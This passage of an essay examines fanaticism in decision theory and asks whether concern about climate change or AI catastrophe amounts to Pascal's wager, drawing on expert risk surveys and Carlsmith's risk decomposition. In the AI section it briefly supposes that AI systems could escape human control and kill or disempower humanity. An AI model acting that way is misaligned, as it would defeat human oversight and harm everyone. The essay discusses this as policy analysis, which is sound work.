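For any target for the world's total value, the sure life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by one life or less. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference even if the shortfall is enormous. If the uncertainty is wide enough, a shortfall of one life or less is so improbable that the gamble gives the better chance of reaching every target. For one family of bell-shaped distributions, the spread must be at least a million lives, which is the sure good divided by the probability of the prize. The gamble then dominates, and even an opponent of fanaticism has to take it. The choice therefore depends on the person's uncertainty about Egypt, which neither option can affect.

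Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. In this example, a donor could settle what happened there through years of excavation. Whatever the excavation revealed, the donor would then have no reason to prefer the gamble. But until it is finished, stochastic dominance requires the donor to take the gamble. Wilkinson finds it irrational to act against a judgment one is certain to reach after learning more.

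### The fanatic's own Egypt problem

Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that fanatics break the same rules. Its counterexamples use the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. But every possible result is finite, so a person who maximizes expected value prefers the game to any result it could have.

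A second, separate game saves one extra life in every case. It stochastically dominates the original, so it is better. But once it has been played, it has saved only a finite number of lives, and the fanatic would rather have the original game, still unplayed. Before the result is known, then, the fanatic prefers the improved game while being certain to regret having it. Wilkinson found the same fault in the donor who waits for the excavation.

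Unaffected events can matter to fanatics too. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a simple version of Russell's objection. Suppose that a St Petersburg game will take place in a distant galaxy if a certain coin lands heads. We can set up a game here that depends on the same coin, and can choose whether heads or tails starts it. Considered alone, the two choices are equally good. With the distant game included, the total number of lives saved is as follows:

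| | Chance ½ | Chance ¼ | Chance ⅛ | … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Our game on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Our game on tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

Tails is now better by stochastic dominance. Something we cannot affect has changed the ranking of our options, so the general principle behind the Egypt argument is false if stochastic dominance holds and lives count equally everywhere without limit.

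Wilkinson replies with a narrower principle, that distant events should not matter when they are statistically independent of our options. The distant game is not independent of ours because both depend on the same coin, but events in ancient Egypt normally are independent of a present choice. The narrower principle still leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson defends the principle on the grounds that whatever a person discovers about Egypt, they still face the same two options, with the same amount added to every result. Learning the result of a St Petersburg game, by contrast, replaces an open gamble with a fixed number.

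This reply seems to rescue the argument from Russell's counterexample. But as Wilkinson acknowledges, the narrower principle and stochastic dominance together imply nearly all of expected value theory. They therefore rule out even mild caution at ordinary odds, such as preferring to save 10 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 21 or none. Anyone who thinks that preference is permissible has a reason to reject the principle, whatever they think about tiny probabilities.

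Fanaticism also leads back to the original wager. A fanatic will give up any finite good for a tiny chance of some larger finite good, and so must do the same for a tiny chance of an infinite good, which would be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue as long as they had any doubt that infinite value was impossible.

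Beckstead and Thomas allow that the two aims may coincide in practice for now, since a flourishing civilization is also most likely to find infinite value if it exists. But the reasons for acting would still be odd. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers a source of infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly count.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

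The standard way to avoid fanaticism is bounded utility, which can approach a ceiling but never pass it, however good the outcome. A person with bounded utility eventually refuses the devil's trades, because the reward's utility is already so close to the ceiling that multiplying the reward by ten adds almost nothing. Russell notes that this view can keep some of the general principles fanatics have to give up. In particular, its followers never choose an option they are certain to reject after learning more.

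But the ceiling causes trouble even at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs an even chance of a vastly longer life.

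Kosonen proves that people who combine bounded utility with total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total well-being, must sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for someone. Suppose a coin flip could decide either whether Ann and Bob both get immensely long, happy lives or neither does, or which one of them gets such a life. Each has an even chance under both options. But a second such life adds little utility near the upper bound, so a person with bounded utility prefers the second option, which guarantees one. They would still prefer it if Bob's reward were slightly smaller, even though it would then be worse for Bob and no better for Ann. This may not trouble someone who values the guarantee that at least one of them will benefit, but it fits poorly with a theory on which only the amount of well-being people have is supposed to matter.

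A ceiling on value does not rule out every long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite exclude a conspiracy theory on which the past was terrible. If the past was as good as the records show, the world is already near the ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an act that helps a few people if the unlikely conspiracy theory is true than one that helps everyone alive if the records are right.

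### Ignoring small chances

Another way to avoid fanaticism is small-probability discounting, which means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. This would allow Pascal to refuse the mugger. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested discounting in 1714. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may do this, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that a rational person should.

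One of Monton's reasons is that people live only once. Maximizing expected value is usually a good policy in the long run, but a person who keeps taking one-in-a-trillion chances will die long before one succeeds. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on countless people's choices, so even fanatical gambles will sometimes succeed if enough people take them. This reply helps with one chance in a trillion, but it helps with one in 10¹⁰⁰ only if unimaginably many people take such gambles. Kosonen describes a universe where Satan persuades the inhabitants of planet after planet to accept near-certain torture for a chance of bliss so small that probably no one ever wins.

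Discounting small probabilities is hard to formulate, though. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But the threshold still creates a sharp jump. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives just below it is no better than a chance of creating one good life just above it.

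Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith in 2016 that small risks add up, so someone who may neglect small probabilities can end up taking an arbitrarily high risk for an arbitrarily small reward. Tarsney reports an argument by Pietro Cibinel that simple discounting can avoid fanaticism only by allowing circular preferences. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

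Such a pump can work on a man who ignores chances below one in 1,000. Suppose he has a ticket that gives him one chance in 800 of a vast prize, but only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, his chance of the prize is one in 1,600, which he ignores, so he pays a little to exchange the ticket for one that gives him a small sure gain on heads. If the coin lands heads, his old ticket would give him one chance in 800, which he does not ignore, so he pays to exchange it back. He now has the ticket he started with and less money. If the coin lands tails, he has paid for the first exchange and wins nothing. He could avoid the loss by deciding on a plan before the toss and sticking to it, but after heads he would have to turn down a trade that his rule favors.

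### Neither required nor forbidden

In an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposed a more modest rule that requires people only to avoid stochastically dominated options. Kosonen explains that, as in the Egypt argument, uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value dominate their alternatives, so a person who follows the rule must take them. Gambles with tiny probabilities become dominant much less readily, so this person is usually allowed to refuse Pascal's mugger. But according to Wilkinson, Tarsney's own reasoning about the number of inhabited planets implies that people must still take many gambles at one chance in a billion, and probably at much longer odds too.

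In the 2023 paper, Tarsney argues that opponents of fanaticism should also avoid the opposite extreme. He defines anti-fanaticism as the view that rationality sometimes requires choosing a sure good over a tiny chance of any prize, however large. Real choices seldom fit this description exactly, because people mostly make small changes to middling probabilities. For example, one more vote slightly raises the chance of winning for a candidate with about even odds, while the voter misses an hour of television. To cover such cases, an anti-fanatic must sometimes prefer a sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

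Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose an anti-fanatic would always rather improve every outcome by one step than shift a one-in-1,000 probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Divide the possible futures into 1,000 equally likely cases. The first trade improves every case by one step but makes case 1 worse by 1,001 steps. The anti-fanatic accepts, since only one case gets worse. The next trade does the same with case 2, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every case has gained 1,000 steps and lost 1,001. The anti-fanatic is certain to be one step worse off than at the start, despite having preferred to make every trade.

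The proof assumes only that every outcome could be a little better, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that preferences should not be circular. Each assumption is hard to reject. Bounded utility satisfies all three, so it cannot be anti-fanatical in this broad sense. For example, if a very good future is already likely, a person with bounded utility may prefer a tiny increase in its probability to a guaranteed benefit, because the world will probably already be near the upper bound of utility, where the benefit adds little.

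Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither accepting it nor rejecting it. They could then leave some long shots and sure goods unranked, so that either choice is permissible. This avoids the circle but gives little guidance to someone deciding where to send $2,000. Russell calls the rejection of fanaticism in Tarsney's earlier theory "half-hearted" because the theory does not rank the gamble below the safe option.

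Even a person who rejects fanaticism may find it hard to ignore the possibility that it is true. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who treats uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, and weighs each theory of value by expected utility. If one of the theories sets no upper limit on utility, the weighted sum has no upper limit either, as long as that theory gets any weight. The person must then choose as a fanatic would, much as someone who gives Pascal's table a one-in-a-billion chance of being right must still take its infinite reward into account. The person could avoid this by following only the theory that seems most likely to be true, but would then have to ignore even a rival that seems almost as likely.

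## Is concern about climate or AI catastrophe a Pascal's wager? The charge since the 1970s

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species with a technique called recombinant DNA. Time's *Doomsday* reported that opponents imagined an altered strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* escaping from a laboratory and causing baffling diseases. In 1977 Anthony Mazzocchi, a spokesman for an American union of oil, chemical and atomic workers, said that if such a disaster had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", people must assume that it would occur.

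In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) discussed the argument that recombinant DNA research should be banned because it might cause a catastrophe. He called this the "doomsday scenario" argument and compared it to Pascal's. It assumes that people should ban anything that might possibly end in catastrophe, which would ban most of science. A new chemical compound might turn out to be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in pollination might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain. Banning the research might also lead to catastrophe. If the climate changed and crops failed, people might starve because nobody had learned to alter plants quickly. Stich likened this possibility to a jealous god who damns only Christians.

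Stich wanted to estimate the risk of the research and weigh it against the benefits. He did not conclude that the research was safe. An epidemic would require someone to create a dangerous strain, and the strain would then have to escape, survive in nature and outcompete other microbes. The risk is the product of these four probabilities, and experiments can measure two of them. Suppose that a strain has at most one chance in 100 of escaping, and that an escaped strain has at most one chance in 1,000 of surviving. Then the risk cannot exceed one in 100,000, even if the other two probabilities are unknown.

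Anthony Kenny suggested in 1985 that nuclear Armageddon has negative infinite utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disarming and keeping nuclear weapons would then both have an expected utility of −∞, because a country that disarms still faces some chance of nuclear war. The infinite loss therefore doesn't favor disarming, though it looks like a powerful reason to do so. Infinite rewards cause the same problem. To choose between the two policies, someone has to ask which makes war less likely.

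### Three tests

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any argument from catastrophe:

- Is the probability tiny, or unsupported by evidence?
- Do the stakes alone decide the matter, so that the conclusion would be the same at any probability above zero?
- Is an opposite catastrophe, caused by the proposed remedy, equally well supported?

An argument has the wager's form if the answer to the first two questions is yes. If the answer to the third is also yes, the argument fails as Pascal's does when rival gods are added to the decision table. For Mazzocchi's argument, all three answers are yes. A large stake alone does not make a decision a Pascal's wager. People buy fire insurance because a fire would be ruinous, but they would not pay the same premium no matter how unlikely a fire was.

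### The climate table

The popular version of the climate wager is a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Warming is dangerous | Warming is not dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | We pay, and avoid catastrophe | We pay for nothing |
| Don't act | Catastrophe | We lose nothing |

Greg Craven, an American science teacher, made this table famous in a 2007 online video. The investor Warren Buffett cited Pascal in making a similar argument in his letter to shareholders in 2016. He wrote that inaction would be foolhardy if there were even a 1% chance of a truly major disaster and delay meant passing a point of no return.

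Buffett gives a probability of 1%, but Craven's table has no probabilities, so it would support action against any threat. Craven himself pointed out that the table works just as well for giant mutant space hamsters, and he concluded that people have to judge how likely each column is.

In 2002 Neil Manson raised a related objection to the precautionary principle. In its strongest form, the principle says that the mere possibility of environmental catastrophe justifies preventing the activity that might cause it. Manson argued that the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. Deep cuts in fossil fuels could conceivably lead to a depression, then political chaos, then nuclear war. The principle would then forbid both the activity and the remedy. But the objection does not work against weaker versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason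 to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious damage, which leaves room to ask how credible each threat is.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a more sophisticated reason to let the worst case decide. His argument, published in 2009, depends on how quickly the probability of disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. Economists often use a formula on which consuming an amount C has a utility of −1/C. If consumption today is 1, its utility is −1. Cutting consumption to a half gives −2, cutting it to a quarter gives −4, and there is no lower limit. Now suppose that climate change has a ½ chance of cutting consumption to a half, a ¼ chance of cutting it to a quarter, and so on. The expected utility is

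(½ × −2) + (¼ × −4) + (⅛ × −8) + … = −1 − 1 − 1 − …,

which is the St Petersburg game in reverse. If the probabilities fell much faster, as they do at the edges of a bell curve, the sum would be finite. Weitzman argued that they don't fall fast enough, because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extremes more likely. His rough figures gave a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C.

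William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, namely that the tail is thick enough and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted the formula would also pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction from an asteroid, which no society does. And people can learn as the planet warms and change course before the worst happens. Weitzman accepted that limiting the possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but answered that the result then depends heavily on where the economist sets the limit, and nobody knows where it belongs. Both seem to be right. Weitzman's argument has the wager's form if the unbounded loss is taken literally, because it outweighs every finite cost, but not if the argument is read as a warning that averages can hide the most important risks.

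The case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on an unbounded loss. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, called human-caused warming unequivocal. It estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, and very likely by between 2 and 5 °C. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century. Harm is the expected result of that warming, and economists can estimate its cost. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, so a measure that avoids a ton for $50 is worth taking. Nordhaus's own model gives much lower damages but still supports a carbon tax that rises over time. Nobody has evidence for Manson's opposite catastrophe, a chain of events from emission cuts to nuclear war,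 that compares with the evidence for warming.

### The charge against AI

AI is a harder case because there is no comparable record of damage. The worry is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and be killed or permanently disempowered. In April 2026, the writer Cory Doctorow debated the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Bengio insisted that the possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow calls this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager" and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that more than $1.4 trillion has already gone into the search for a machine god, and that no amount of failure would prove that one won't be found with the next trillion.

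That is a good question for investors, but it does not apply to Bengio, who wants precautions against such a machine, not unlimited spending to create it. He and Doctorow disagree mainly about probability. Doctorow does not think current methods will lead to intelligence, and anyone who agrees with him will see Bengio's argument as an appeal to stakes alone.

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, compares concern about AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He imagines con artists who claim to be aliens in need of vast resources. If people paid them all, the world's productivity would collapse and nothing would be left for a real alien, so Cohen would ask the mugger for evidence first. This is sound advice, but it settles the case of AI only if there is no evidence of the danger.

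Some people adopt the wager openly. Toby Stuart (2025), in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make*, uses it to argue for reforming education and labor markets, because the burden of preparing for AI is small compared with the harm of being unprepared. The philosopher Derek Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), follows Pascal more closely. He starts from three premises: a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI has a plausible chance of causing it. He specifies a "plausible" chance to exclude fears such as the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth.

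So far this is an argument against building AI, and Hájek and Jackson cite Leben's article as one. But Leben adds an opposite catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it has no superintelligent AI to save it. He borrows the idea from an Isaac Asimov story in which the universe is running down and only a computer might find a way to reverse it. Leben holds that the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that we should build it.

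The cancellation doesn't work. Finite benefits cannot break a tie between two infinite losses. If infinite losses can differ in size, as in the repaired versions of Pascal's wager, the option with the smaller chance of extinction is better, and the finite benefits matter only if the chances are exactly equal. Leben gives no reason to think they are equal. His second catastrophe could also be billions of years away, which would be a reason to build AI eventually but hardly a reason to build it this century.

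### How large is the probability?

Yudkowsky answered the general charge in a 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that when people hear of a gamble with a huge payoff, they assume that its probability must be tiny or that some opposite possibility must cancel it, but neither follows from the size of the payoff. More recently, for *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and none gave a number like one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, which is still far too large to call Pascalian.

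People who chose to work on AI safety are a poor sample, though. So were the people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard. Their average estimate beforehand was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Broader surveys give lower numbers:

| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
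| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause | Mean 5%, of which AI contributes about 3 points |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey of researchers. Depending on how they worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The Metaculus figures appear in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%. The expert panel's forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The same experts put the risk by 2030 at only 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

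Some headline figures describe disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for most of its 24 risks if nobody acts over the next five years. But the University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. These results may justify a great deal of regulation, but they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

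The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. Even if every estimate were right, there would be a 37% chance of this result (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so it does little to show whether the true risks were 1% or one in a million.

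Agreement among forecasters does not fix this. When *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models, 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from many of the same human writings, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Any species still around to make forecasts must have survived so far, which weakens the stronger claim in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct.

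Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does count against anyone who treats 5% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is tiny, because the same ignorance undermines an estimate of one in a billion. One way forward is the method Stich used for DNA research. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps in 2021, including whether people will build powerful AI systems with goals of their own by 2070, whether controlling them will be hard, and whether they will disempower humanity. He multiplied his estimates:

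0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his total to above 10%. A skeptic who halves all six of his original numbers gets 0.08%, or about one in 1,200, which most people would take seriously if the outcome were the end of humanity. Unlike Stich, Carlsmith could not measure any of his steps in a laboratory, so his result is still a judgment. But his steps give critics specific claims to dispute, which the mugger never does. On this evidence, the probability is very uncertain but doesn't look tiny.

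Slowing AI down might be just as dangerous as letting it advance. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that any slowdown will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. A pause by careful developers might also hand the lead to reckless ones. These are serious concerns, and a policy to slow AI could do more harm than good. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of catastrophe five times higher in a world with rapid progress than in one with slow progress, but their forecasts don't show what would happen if a government tried to slow progress. Weighing these risks is ordinary policy analysis with poor data, which Mazzocchi's principle would have made unnecessary.

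### One donor's chance

A large total risk does not mean that any one person has a large chance of changing it. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a $2,000 donation would remove one billionth of that risk. The probability that the donation saves the world is

0.05 × 0.000000001 = 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 20 billion. With about eight billion people alive, that is worth 0.4 lives in expectation. In Wilkinson's example the same sum would certainly save one person from malaria, so a donor who counts only people now alive should choose the malaria charity. A government program that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would be another matter, since it would save eight million lives in expectation.

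The donor's answer changes if future people count. If we include Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives and give them Tarsney's 1% chance, the donation is worth 5 × 10³⁹ lives. A commenter on Brennan's post points out that many critics have this calculation in mind when they call AI safety a Pascal's wager. They accept that extinction might be likely, but object to letting a small chance of an astronomically large future outrank everything else. The commenter adds that a high risk of extinction strengthens the objection, because it makes such a future less likely.

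Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written on AI forecasting, compared trying to prevent extinction at long odds to voting and wearing a seat belt. A vote in an American presidential election has on average about one chance in 60 million of deciding the result, and the risk of dying on a ten-mile drive is roughly one in eight million. Gregory Lewis argues similarly in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. These comparisons support the case for a career that might have one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe. They give less support to the donor, whose chance of one in 20 billion is over 300 times smaller than the voter's. A seat belt also protects its wearer on thousands of trips, so the small risks add up within one life.

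At such long odds, the donor must also consider the chance of doing harm. Research meant to make AI safer might make it more capable, and so speed up the development of the systems the donor fears. If the chance of making things worse were also about one in 20 billion, the donation would have no expected benefit, however many future lives were at stake. The donor therefore needs a reason to think the money is more likely to help than to hurt, and evidence that the total risk is 5% is not such a reason.

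Kosonen argues, in a paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, that discounting small probabilities would not defeat longtermism, because the risk of extinction in the next century is too high to ignore. Longtermism also doesn't depend on there being 10⁵² future lives. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of lasting another million years, with 100 million births a year. That would mean 10¹⁴ future lives, and the expected value of the donation would be 0.1 × 10¹⁴ × 5 × 10⁻¹¹ = 500 lives.

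The donor's own chance of making a difference would still fall below most thresholds. Kosonen answers that people who each ignore such chances can do badly as a group. If a billion donors could together remove the 5% risk, but each ignored their one-in-20-billion chance of making a difference, nobody would give and the risk would remain. This is a good reason for the billion to agree on a joint plan, or for a government to tax them and fund the work. It is less persuasive to a single donor who has no say over the others and could save someone from malaria today.
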